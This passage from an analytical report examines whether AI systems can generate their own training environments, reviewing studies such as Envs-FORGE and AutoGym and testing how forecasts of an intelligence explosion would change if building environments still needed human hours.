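With eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 26%. Bugs with p near that value are also useful for training the solver, because with two successes in eight attempts, the multiplier in Bay and Yearick's formula is 87% of its maximum.

With a plain prompt, the model settled into making bugs with superficial one-line changes that taught it little, despite the reward. Training worked better when Wei and colleagues told the model to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes. It also worked better when the model kept making new bugs than when it trained only on bugs from earlier rounds.

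*SWE-growth* (2026) adds a teacher, a second model that attempts the same bugs but does not change during training. If the teacher fixes a bug that the student can't, the bug is at least solvable. PAIRED used its second maze solver in much the same way.

### One task from seed to acceptance

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing command-line tasks, called seeds, and adjusts each one to the model being trained. In one seed, the model had to set up a complete logging system on a server, which meant installing a service, routing and rotating its logs, and writing a script to detect crashes and errors. The model failed every recorded attempt.

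The program considers six changes to a seed. It can make the task harder, easier or merely different, and it can keep to the same skills or move to neighbouring ones. It assumes that making a task easier raises the pass rate by 25 percentage points, or by 16 if the skills change too. Then it scores each option by how close the predicted pass rate is to 50%:

score = exp(−(predicted pass rate − 0.5)² / 0.08)

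| Change to the logging task | Predicted pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, same skills | 25% | 0.46 |
| Easier, neighbouring skills | 16% | 0.24 |
| Harder or merely different | 0% | 0.04 |

The program therefore chose an easier task that requires the same skills. A language model rewrote the instructions, data files, reference solution, tests and container together. The new task supplies fixed log files instead of a live server. The model attempting the task must find any service that restarted more than three times in five minutes, count the warnings and errors, and list the five latest errors.

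Software then checked the new task for missing files and for overlap with the benchmarks. It built the container, ran the reference solution and ran the tests on the result. The solution passed, so the task entered the training set. When a solution fails, the language model can try to repair the task. Wu and colleagues needed 291 attempts to get 100 accepted tasks, at about 29,000 tokens per accepted task. Even at $10 per million tokens, each accepted task would cost about 29 cents.

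A passing reference solution shows that a task is possible, but not that the tests reject wrong work, because tests that accept anything would also accept the reference solution. The solution and tests could also share a mistake. If the model that writes a task reads 03/04 as 4 March in both, the task passes the check, but a solver that reasonably reads the date as 3 April gets no reward.

### Generated tasks that don't work

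To measure how often generated websites fail, Zhang and colleagues had a language model create 500 sites for shopping, banking, health care and other uses, with 6,842 tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. The sites looked plausible, but a form might have no submit button, or a page no link leading to it.

Simple programmed checks raised the share of workable tasks only to 53.2%. Adding AI checkers for structure, content, consistency and the steps of each task, and fixing the problems they found, raised it to 94.8%. People's success rate on the tasks rose from 36.9% to 91.4%. The whole process took 18 minutes per site.

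The most important check was whether a task could be finished at all. Without it, the trained model's success rate on new generated sites was 38.5%, compared with 58.7% under the full method. Faults that made tasks impossible were less common than content errors but did more harm. An impossible task wastes attempts, and under this training method it can also teach the model that good actions lead to failure.

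Chae and colleagues had four graduate students examine a small sample of tasks from the copied websites. The students could carry out 90% of them, but the grader was right only 76% of the time. Many errors occurred because resetting a site's database filled it with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Running the answer program again usually fixed this. Since about a quarter of the graders in this sample were wrong, methods for checking correctness seem less established for websites than Li and colleagues suggest. They regard these methods as well established, in contrast to methods for measuring variety and realism.

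Broken tasks can also be mistaken for hard ones. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 350 office tasks and tested Claude Opus 4.6 on them, counting a task as hard if its average score was below 30%. At first, 57% of the tasks (about 200) were hard. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained, of which 39% (about 109) were hard. So nearly half of the apparently hard tasks had probably been faulty.

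AutoGym's settings can change the difficulty, as Opus 4.6's results show:

| Office tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' generator | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| AutoGym, easier settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

A lab training Opus 4.6 might prefer the easier settings, which give more than three times as many medium tasks. Hard tasks would also be useful, but only those the model sometimes solves.

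Noronha and colleagues estimate that generating a task costs $2 to $5, compared with $500 to $1,000 for an expert to write one. The gap is probably smaller, because they also say an expert needs 1 to 1.5 hours per task, which would cost $100 to $150 at $100 an hour. The $2 to $5 also leaves out the cost of having people check every office task the researchers kept. If each check took 15 minutes, it would cost $25 at the same rate, several times as much as generating the task.

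### Results on tests that people made

Most of these studies tested their models on benchmarks that people had built separately:

| Study | What people still did | Model trained | Result on human-made tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Wrote the original code and fixes | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified: 22% to 64% |
| Wei and colleagues | Wrote the code, which the model received ready to run | Meta's Code World Model, before reinforcement learning | SWE-bench Verified: up 10.4 points; SWE-bench Pro: up 7.8 |
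| Wu and colleagues | Supplied 100 existing tasks | Qwen 3.5, 35 billion | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 23.0% to 29.4%; SWE-bench Verified: 73.4% to 77.1% |
| Chae and colleagues | Chose the websites and supplied screenshots | Qwen3, 4 billion | WebArena-Lite: 7.9% to 13.9%; Mind2Web-Online: 13.2% to 20.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Specified the kinds of website | A network with under 10 million parameters | WebShop: 43.8%, against 29.6% after training on unrepaired sites |
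| Noronha and colleagues | Checked every office task | An unnamed 8-billion model | None; only its training reward rose |

The biggest gain is the weakest evidence that AI can improve itself, because Zhao and colleagues trained their model to imitate 71,498 attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model. Their tasks were a good way to collect DeepSeek's expertise, but the experiment didn't test whether the smaller model could have learned from its own attempts. Their paper also gives the final score as 60% in one place.

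Some of the other gains came from training details. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on the repaired sites with only a pass-or-fail reward scored 37.2% on WebShop. Adding credit for partial progress raised the score further, to 43.8%. In Wu and colleagues' study, a simple prompt for related tasks raised the Terminal-Bench score to 27.3%, and choosing the difficulty carefully added only about two points more.

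Chae and colleagues' Qwen model more than doubled its score on Mind2Web-Online's medium tasks, but its score on the hard tasks fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Scores generally improved as the number of training websites grew.

Wei and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a model building its own training. The same model created and fixed the bugs, and throughout the run it outscored a copy trained on human-written or human-selected bug reports and tests from the same repositories. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, but the model never saw such descriptions during self-play. Its advantage may have come from the steady supply of new bugs at a suitable difficulty. However, the experiment used only one base model, and people had written all the code it broke.

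### Making tasks the maker can't do

A model that can't do a task may not be able to write the task, provide a solution or recognise a right answer, so this approach could be circular. Envs-FORGE has this limit because it discards any task that the writing model can't solve. This isn't a problem when a strong model writes tasks for a weaker one, but it limits how much the strongest model can improve by training on its own tasks.

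One way for a model to build a task it can't solve is to start from the solution. A model can delete a 300-line module without being able to rewrite it, just as a program can multiply two large primes without being able to factor the product. The original code proves that the task has a solution, and its tests can be used to check other solutions.

A second way is to give the task's maker information that the solver has to find. In one AutoGym task, a manager has heard that suppliers in Asia are doing fine and asks whether they are really "hitting the mark this quarter". The generator planned the solution first, then built a table of 800 deliveries and a list of company policies around it. The solver has to work out that 78 of the 96 relevant deliveries, or 81.25%, were on time, and find the right target, which is 90%. A similar policy with an 85% target applies to something else. A program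 calculates the correct answer from the finished data, so the generator doesn't have to guess it.

The harder AutoGym tasks show that a model can write tasks that are difficult for a more capable one. Sonnet 4.6 wrote tasks that Opus 4.6, the stronger model, usually failed and that human inspectors judged to be sound. Some of the difficulty may be artificial, because AutoGym makes tasks harder by adding misleading records and making the questions vaguer. At one of the vaguest settings, a question about how many students have dropped out becomes "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?", where ACEN is the body that accredits the course. Practice on such questions might teach a model to research carefully or merely to guess the intended question.

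Real software can also serve as the reference, as in Mechanize's replication training. More computing power can help too, because with reliable tests, a model that seldom succeeds can make many attempts, identify a successful one and learn from it.

All these methods need something outside the model's judgement, such as working code, a database or a mathematical rule, to determine which answers are correct. Wei and colleagues left written bug reports out of their self-play because free-form text is hard to judge automatically. The same problem is much worse for a legal strategy or a research plan. A model can create a task by removing a clause from a good contract and asking for the clause to be restored, but a different clause might be just as good, and no test suite can check whether it is.

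Self-play also can't supply facts that are in neither the model nor its environment. Wei and colleagues consider a person learning from only a Python interpreter. The person could master the language but would learn little about what real codebases contain. For office work, the equivalent material is often private, which is one reason vendors want recordings from banks and law firms.

### Greenblatt's 24-hour threshold

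In a footnote to his 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that a model would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to build high-quality environments mostly on its own, with people only making suggestions. He based this on his view that engineers take a few days to build a new class of environments. He expected models to reach that time horizon around 2028.

METR's update of November 2026 put the best models' horizon at about 40 hours, but at 50% reliability. The horizon at 80% is shorter, because a model has to succeed more often. How much shorter depends on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the threshold is close under a wide range of assumptions:

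| 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 80% horizon in November 2026 | Reaches 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 20 hours | December 2026 |
| One fifth | 8 hours | May 2027 |
| One tenth | 4 hours | September 2027 |

Models had probably not crossed Greenblatt's threshold by November 2026, but they are likely to cross it well before 2028. The threshold may be too low. Raising it to 40 hours, about the time a Mechanize engineer spends on one task, would add about 2.7 months to each date.

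A bigger problem is that METR's time horizon mostly measures work that a program can grade, while much of the work of building an environment is deciding what the grader should accept. Models had already failed at a similar job when METR asked them to design AI evaluations. A model could therefore exceed a time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks and still build poor environments. However, the tasks generated in 2026 fit Greenblatt's expectation that AI would help people build environments before it could build them alone.

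### Automation inside the laboratories

Developers such as DeepSeek and Reflection already train on tasks that AI helped to make, though Reflection also bought some. Anthropic has published figures on automation, but they aren't specific to environments. In September 2026 it estimated, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In an October securities filing, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Mechanize's experience with AI agents shows that AI can write most of the code without doing most of the job.

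Companies kept hiring people to build tasks. In 2026 Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to the work, and Mercor's contractors logged 2.5 million hours in one quarter. This spending suggests that AI could not yet build equally good environments alone.

However, heavy hiring is compatible with rapid automation. If AI cut the human labour per task from 40 hours to 8, and cheaper tasks led laboratories to order ten times as many, total human hours would double. Laboratories may also use AI for routine tasks and pay people for those that need expert judgement, which fits the rising price of good coding tasks. The hiring figures also date from the spring and early summer, and at METR's doubling time, the time horizon roughly tripled in the following six months.

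### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful measure would be the human time spent on each accepted task, including checks and repairs, for tasks that the best current model sometimes fails. Laboratories could report it for each new model. If it fell from hours to a few minutes in law and finance as well as software, AI would be building most of its own environments, however many people the laboratories employed. A fall only in software would leave a shortage in fields where grading takes judgement.

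A laboratory could also directly compare AI-made tasks with expert-made ones. It would have its best model build 2,000 insurance tasks without human corrections, and pay experts to build another 2,000 at $2,000 per task, or $4 million in total. It would train two copies of the model with equal compute, one on each set, and test both on tasks from insurers that had contributed to neither set. The laboratory should then have the copy trained on AI-made tasks build the next set, and repeat this several times, because one round of improvement could come from skills that the model already had but used unreliably. If the scores kept rising over five rounds, the model would be producing useful new practice for itself. If they stalled after one or two while the expert tasks still helped, people would be supplying something that the model could not.

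## How timeline and takeoff models count the work of building environments

Timeline models estimate when AI will be able to do most AI research, and takeoff models estimate how fast AI will improve after that. If people still have to build many of the tasks that AI trains on, these models may overstate the speed-up from automating coding. None of the best-known models tracks the hours people spend building environments, although one includes a guess at how long that work would take.

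Most of them use a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced to describe research in general:

growth rate of software = constant × (research effort)^λ × (software)^(−β)

"Software" here means how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The number β sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better. The models differ mainly in what they count as research effort and whether AI can supply it. Several also divide work into tasks that AI gradually takes over, following Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model.

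### Models without a term for data

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment. What AI can do depends on effective compute (raw compute × software efficiency, S). Software improves according to this equation:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ × S^(−φ)

I is spending on software research, θ sets how productive that spending is, and φ plays the role of β.

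Epoch AI writes that this part of the model "abstracts away from important non-compute inputs like data availability and quality". If a user counted payments for environments as part of I, a dollar paid to Mercor's experts would improve software in the model exactly as much as a dollar spent on new algorithms, and a company could never run short of good experts. Epoch AI defends the simplification by arguing that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software. Much of the evidence for that comes from pretraining, where the web supplied the text.

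Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, leave out even more. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, which improves like this:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is the computing power a company uses for experiments. The model does not include researchers, either human or AI. If compute grows steadily, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. OpenAI's projections show its compute growth slowing after about 2028. With that slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues predict that AI will do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

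When an appendix adds human researchers to the model, halving compute growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. But this version measures labour by OpenAI's headcount, which would miss most of the contractors who write tasks for vendors.

Recent progress is hard to explain with compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, roughly threefold a year. By their formula, the horizon's recent growth of about tenfold a year would require compute to grow about as fast. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI's spending on research compute will only double in 2026, and chips don't get cheaper nearly fast enough to make up the difference. Something else probably helped, though the formula describes long-run growth and could miss a temporary burst.

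### Data counted as software

A software intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that comes from better software on a fixed stock of hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts at the point where AI has taken over all the work of AI researchers:

growth rate of S = constant × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

L = d × S

L is the thinking that goes into research, C is the fixed amount of compute for experiments, and d is a constant. Because AI does all the research, better software increases L, which improves the software further. Harder problems slow this improvement.

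Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. Substituting L = d × S makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λα − β), or S^0.05. Because the exponent is slightly above zero, each doubling of software at first takes about 3% less time than the one before. Forethought expresses the same condition as a ratio, r = λα/β, with progress accelerating if r is above 1. The median is 1.2. Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one.

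Forethought defines "software" as "all the sources of AI progress other than additional compute", including data. Automated researchers in the equation therefore improve training data as easily as they improve algorithms. Forethought acknowledges it doesn't model how AI would generate synthetic data. It also says making high-quality data may take a lot of compute that companies didn't need to use in the past.

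Forethought's estimate of r has a related weakness because none of its adjustments accounts for the cost of making new training data. The estimate starts at 1.4, a figure from image recognition. Forethought raises this to about 4 to include capability gains from better training and from techniques applied after pretraining. It then lowers the figure to 1.2, mainly because hardware would stop growing and improvements would get harder to find. Researchers in image recognition could use the same labelled photographs for years, so their record is weak evidence about research that needs new tasks for each advance.

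One reader of the paper objected to counting data as software. The reader thought much recent progress had come from finally having enough compute to use existing text, and did not see how more researchers could find more of it. The reader asked whether the model assumed that AI would generate new data. The reply was that failing to think carefully about data was "one of the biggest weaknesses of this model" and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion.

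That criticism came from one of the paper's authors, evidently Tom Davidson. The reader thanked "Tom" for the reply, and the forum version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* refers to earlier work by "Myself and Daniel Eth". He said AI would have to do what human researchers do now, including finding untapped sources, creating virtual environments and writing worked examples. He doubted that it would find anything as easy to use as the internet. But internet text is poorly suited to teaching many real-world tasks, so he thought abundant AI labour might do better by writing lessons for the skills that most need improving. The reader answered that this significantly limited how much the model changed their mind.

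### Data assumed to keep pace

The AI 2027 project, which published a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in April 2025, based its dates on existing trends. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time horizon trend. Without the adjustments for AI speeding up research and for doublings getting easier, the formula is:

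time remaining = log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

At METR's latest figures, going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

The doubling time doesn't show the work of building environments separately because, as Greenblatt argues, the past trend already includes it. If the supply of good tasks fell behind the need for them, the forecast date would be too early.

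Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its central steps are:

research effort = research taste × experiments

growth rate of S = research effort × S^(−β)

Research taste is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The number of experiments depends on both coding labour and compute, and the model limits how far either can replace the other, so even an unlimited number of automated coders could not make up for a lack of chips. The model has no similar limit for environments.

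Lifland writes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the timelines model implicitly assumes that "any data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress". Under this assumption, if automation made algorithms improve ten times as fast, data would also improve ten times as fast. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least if companies can't fully rely on synthetic data. In December 2025 he had already put his own median date for the full automation of coding at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown errors in the model. He didn't say how much of the delay came from each.

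Later updates changed the dates but kept this assumption. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's coders. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and guessed that automated coding would correspond to an uplift of about 20. He expects uplift minus one to double every five months, so its rise from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This method has the same hidden assumption as the time horizon method, because companies were also building environments while uplift grew.

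The same update added a step that earlier versions of the model had ignored, the time a company needs to train a new AI with its improved software. Including it made takeoff somewhat slower. In his own forecast, Brendan Halstead also allowed for delays the model might have missed. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts in nearly every field. Forecasters could allow for the time needed to build environments in the same way.

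Epoch AI takes a similar position in *AI 2030*, a report on where current trends lead. Epoch accepts that finding enough data for much larger training runs may be hard, but expects the problem to be "surmountable" with synthetic data and material such as images and audio.

### Environment building as a step of its own

The forecast that comes closest to counting this work is the one AI 2027 made for the period after automated coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, ask how long human researchers alone would take to turn a superhuman coder into an AI that matches the best researchers. They then divide by the speed-up from AI:

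calendar time = time with human researchers alone ÷ AI speed-up

They considered four possibilities:

| What the superhuman coder still needs | Probability | Time with human researchers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| New environments that need no more compute | 25% | 2 years (range 1 to 4) |
| New environments that need much more compute | 30% | About 5 years (range 2 to 15) |
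| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years (range 2 to 15) |

They give a 55% chance that the missing skills require new environments. In the two-year case, they say the bottleneck is "the design, construction, & testing of the new training environments". The tasks might include replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. They acknowledge that right answers are hard to get for such tasks, but think that what worked for training coders may also work here with some adjustment.

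Dividing by the AI speed-up then removes most of the delay. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up software progress by a factor of five, and an AI that matches the best researchers by a factor of 25. Two years of human work would then take about five months or one month, respectively. This calculation applies the same speed-up to building environments as to the rest of research.

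Suppose six months of those two years were spent on decisions that only people could make, such as what a grader should accept. At a fivefold speed-up, the other 18 months would shrink to 3.6, for a total of 9.6 months, about twice the original estimate. At 25-fold, the total would be 6.7 months, seven times the original estimate, because the six months of human decisions would not shrink.

In the later stages of their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland no longer separate environments from software, which they define as "the algorithms and data used to convert compute into more capable AIs".

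| Treatment of data | Forecasts | What the treatment implies for environments |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | *GATE*; Whitfill and colleagues | They are never scarce, or their supply grows with compute |
| Part of software | Forethought; most of *Takeoff Forecast* | Automated researchers improve them along with algorithms |
| Assumed to keep pace | *Timelines Forecast*; the AI Futures Model | They improve in step with past trends or with algorithms |
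| A separate input | One step of *Takeoff Forecast* | They take people years to build, but AI speeds up the work like any other |

### Adding human hours to a progress equation

A simpler relative of the AI Futures Model makes it easy to see what these assumptions do. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reduced 33 parameters to eight. The progress equation is:

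growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

In the equation, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as many people as it would without AI when f is 50%, and a hundred times as many when f is 99%. The equation has no term for data, so it includes building environments at most as one of the research tasks that AI gradually takes over.

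In METR's model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year in January 2026, or 2.3 doublings a year. The model's range for f at that date is 25% to 50%, and its other ranges allow α to be 0.2. If f jumped from 50% to 99% overnight while staff, compute and software stayed the same, each remaining task would get 50 times as many people. The growth rate would rise by a factor of 50^0.2, or 2.2, to 5.1 doublings a year, which is 34-fold growth.

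Now suppose that each doubling also requires h hours of human work on environments, which AI can't do, and that people can supply H hours a year. The number of doublings per year becomes:

the smaller of (doublings from the original equation) and (H / h)

Let H be 6 million hours, about what Meta's 3,000 engineers would work in a year. Nobody has published a value for h, so the values below are only illustrations.

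| Version of the equation | Yearly growth with 50% of tasks automated | Yearly growth with 99% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 doublings (5 times) | 5.1 doublings (34 times) |
| 1 million human hours per doubling | 2.3 doublings (5 times) | 5.1 doublings (34 times) |
| 2 million human hours per doubling | 2.3 doublings (5 times) | 3.0 doublings (8 times) |
| Human environment work has a quarter of labour's influence | 2.3 doublings (5 times) | 4.2 doublings (18 times) |

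If each doubling requires 2 million hours, the shortage has no effect until AI automates the other work, and then it removes most of the speed-up. After three years at these rates, software would be about 500 times as efficient, compared with 39,000 times in the original version.

The last row is a milder version, in which more work on algorithms can partly make up for missing environments. It splits α into 0.15 for work that AI can take over and 0.05 for environment work by a fixed number of people. Progress still speeds up, but less.

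A forecaster can't tell from past growth which row is right, because any requirement up to 2.6 million hours per doubling is consistent with fivefold growth before automation. A model that fits the historical trend perfectly could still be badly wrong about what happens next. At 2.6 million hours, automating the other research would bring no speed-up, while a requirement below 1.2 million would not limit the speed-up.

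The limit might not last. METR assumes that the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029. If the number of people building environments doubled too, the limit in the third row would rise from 3 to 6 doublings in a year and stop mattering. AI could also reduce the hours that people spend on each environment. The limit would last only if the work were both hard to automate and hard to hire for.

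### Which forecasts would change most

Forethought's forecast is the most sensitive, because its result depends on AI supplying all the research labour. If a fixed number of people must supply a share k of labour's influence, L grows with S^(1−k) instead of S, and r falls from 1.2 to 1.2 × (1 − k). When k is one sixth, r is 1 and progress in the median case no longer accelerates.

Forethought considers values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Over that range, the probability that progress will initially accelerate falls from 58% to 50% if k is one sixth, and to 40% if k is one third. If each doubling needed a fixed number of human hours and no more people were available, progress could not keep accelerating at any value of r.

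*Takeoff Forecast* would also change a lot, since it divides years of human work by speed-ups of up to 25. The AI Futures Model should change less for the period before automated coding, when past trends are a better guide to the supply of environments, and more for the period after. In *GATE*, the effect would depend on whether extra money could attract enough skilled people. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues would change least, because it includes no speed-up from AI researchers. It would be too optimistic only if the supply of environments grew more slowly than compute.

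Davidson and Lifland describe this weakness in their own models most clearly, though only Lifland estimates its effect on his dates. Epoch AI lists the omission of data from *GATE* as a limitation but doesn't say which way including it would move the results. Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption that compute drives all algorithmic progress contestable, but their concern is about research labour rather than data.

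Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) roughly estimates the error. Its author writes that forecasts of an explosion, "including my own", have been too aggressive if data quality becomes much harder to improve. Even so, the author would be surprised if the explosion took more than twice as long. In the example with 2 million human hours, each doubling takes 1.7 times as long as in the original equation, which is within that bound, but a requirement of 2.4 million hours would exceed it.

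## Whether a shortage of environments would slow AI that improves itself

If AI systems come to do most AI research, they will need practice tasks harder than any people have built, and need them quickly. Forethought argued in September 2026 that this need would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, expects a shortage of data to delay the explosion by years. Nathan Lambert, who helps train open language models, doubts that an explosion is coming at all, partly because he expects data to be a hard problem for AI.

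### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought separates three things a company's data can lack: quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more of what the company already has, such as extra coding environments of the same difficulty. Quality means data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as harder coding environments. Coverage means data that teaches skills missing from the collection. For example, a company may have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how an analyst builds one.

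It also divides the future into three phases. First, continued scaling brings AI up to human level at AI research. Then an intelligence explosion follows inside data centres, and finally AI learns the other jobs in the economy.

Forethought's largest concession is about the industry's current phase, in which there is plenty of code to train on but little data that demonstrates good research judgement. If reinforcement learning keeps transferring poorly to new tasks, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research. A shortage of environments could therefore considerably delay the start of an intelligence explosion, even if Forethought is right about what happens after that.

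Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to matter much during an intelligence explosion. Better software reaches the same capability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the architecture behind language models, from millions of tutorials, posts and codebases. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it, and environments built around the old ways of working will be less useful. AI might match people on existing techniques but fall behind them on the ones it invented. Forethought calls the extra work needed to close this gap a "paradigm tax". It thinks companies can close the gap by having AI write many varied examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer of them.

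Forethought expects that by the end of the intelligence explosion, AI will learn from about as few examples as a person does. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each job. Many firms would refuse to hand over data that protects them from competitors, but Forethought replies that an AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a private model for each firm. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

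### Replacing the experts who improve data

Forethought's argument about data quality is the most relevant to environments. Companies now improve their data largely by extracting what people already know. For example, an expert records how to design an experiment, or a vendor builds a task around software that people wrote. Forethought calls the best data available this way the human-quality ceiling. To exceed it, AI would have to construct better data itself.

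Self-improving AI could get new training material in several ways. A model can think for a long time to produce a good demonstration, and its successor can train on the result. A model can also build environments for tasks it can't yet do. Forethought points out that human experts already build environments for tasks they can't do themselves, and that a model's successful attempts are then better than any human demonstration. An AI company can also observe where its models fail at AI research in-house. Human experts can help until fairly late in the intelligence explosion.

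Forethought accepts that constructing data is harder than extracting it, but expects this to slow every step by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would go from human level to somewhat superhuman in four months, then reach superintelligence in one more month. If each step took 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second one and a half, so progress would still accelerate.

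A fixed amount of human work per step would slow the shorter steps proportionally more. If each step needed one extra month of human work on environments, a four-month step would take five months, a one-month step would take two, and a later one-week step would take five weeks. Forethought's conclusion therefore holds only if AI takes over the experts' work or the amount of work needed keeps shrinking.

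Dwarkesh Patel now thinks AI can take it over. In an August 2026 debate with Ryan Greenblatt, he still doubted that AI could match a Kissinger or a Steve Jobs "without the relevant world data", according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*. By November he expected superintelligence by 2030, and he explains the change in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

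In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a critic who objected that he was assuming AI would "just automate data". He answers that machine-learning researchers improve data without being experts in anything else. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, had compared training data and model designs from 2019 onwards and found that data explained more of the progress in pretraining, mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. If researchers can make these improvements without other expertise, an AI that can do machine-learning research can make them too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most measured software progress might come from better data, which would make data a large part of what AI has to automate.

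However, Patel and Han studied pretraining, where researchers had to sort text that already existed. A filter can remove bad legal writing from a collection, but it can't produce a grader for a legal memo. AI companies pay lawyers and bankers to build tasks because their own researchers lack legal and financial knowledge. Patel's evidence is therefore stronger for pretraining data than for environments.

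### The case for a longer delay

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out Reed's doubts about the explosion itself. AI research includes running huge computing clusters, coordinating many projects and choosing what to try next. People learn these skills through experience, and much of what they know is not written down. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could add several years.

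Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that human expertise is a severe bottleneck. His company builds tasks that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and few top specialists in such attacks are available to hire. He warned that anyone who expands too quickly will "just produce slop". McIntyre benefits if buyers think good environments are scarce, but his account fits what other founders told Barber and Denain about quality control.

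Lambert's argument is broader. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, he expects AI to become central to AI development while three kinds of friction keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential:

- AI can automate research with one clear number to improve, but building a good general model means balancing many goals at once.
- Extra agents bring smaller and smaller gains because they propose similar ideas and wait for the same few people. A researcher may manage four agents well, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day.
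- People decide who gets the computing power, and they won't hand billions of dollars' worth to AI systems without supervision.

Only part of this concerns environments. If Lambert is right, unlimited environments would still leave the second and third frictions in place.

### If a fifth of the work still needs people

Lambert illustrates the limits of extra agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. The same rule applies to building environments:

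speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of the work that still needs people, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. A Mechanize engineer spends about 40 hours on a task. If a fifth of that still needs a person (h = 0.2), that part takes 8 hours. AI working 30 times faster (s = 30) does the other 32 hours of work in 64 minutes. The whole task then takes about 9 hours, which is 4.4 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the task would still take 8 hours, which is only 5 times as fast.

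| Share that still needs people | Speed-up if AI does the rest 30 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 5 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 5% | 12 | 20 |
| 1% | 23 | 100 |
| None | 30 | No limit |

If humans still do 20% of the work, doubling AI's speed again would raise the total speed-up only from 4.4 times to 4.7 times. Handing half of that human work to AI would raise it to 7.7 times.

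Forethought roughly estimates that when AI matches human researchers, software progress will be only about three times as fast as before, because experiments still need compute. If the need for environments grows in step with software progress, builders who work 4.4 times as fast can keep up. Environments would become the limit only if people still had to do more than about 31% of the original work.

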